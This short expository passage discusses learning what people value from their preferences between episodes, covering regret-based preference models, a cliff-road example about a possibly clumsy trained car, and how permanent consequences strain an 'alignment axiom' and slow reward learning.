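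It is also unclear which future she should imagine. Dandekar and colleagues describe a short road along a cliff and a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but if she chooses it and the trained car turns out to be clumsy, the car may go over the edge. In their simulations, when the system could not avoid making many random moves, it usually did better if the people who trained it expected those moves than if they expected perfect play. Regret in its original form assumes perfect play, so someone who answers by it would not account for the random moves.

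The alignment axiom also requires something that matters more for long-run goals: the person must believe that where an episode ends has no effect on how often each situation occurs in the very long run. The robot meets this condition because it always reaches the treasure eventually, but the condition rules out permanent consequences. If one episode ends with the extinction of a species, and she thinks the world would otherwise have been better by 1 every year forever, no finite estimate for the end of that episode is low enough to reflect the loss.

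If she thought the loss would last only 1,000 years, an estimate of −1,000 would be enough. But in Marklund and Van Roy's simulations, multiplying one person's estimates by two, four or eight made learning the rewards much slower, because differences in the estimates increasingly determined the answers. So a program needs more comparisons to learn what a person values when her choices between episodes depend more on the distant future, unless the episodes end in the same place.
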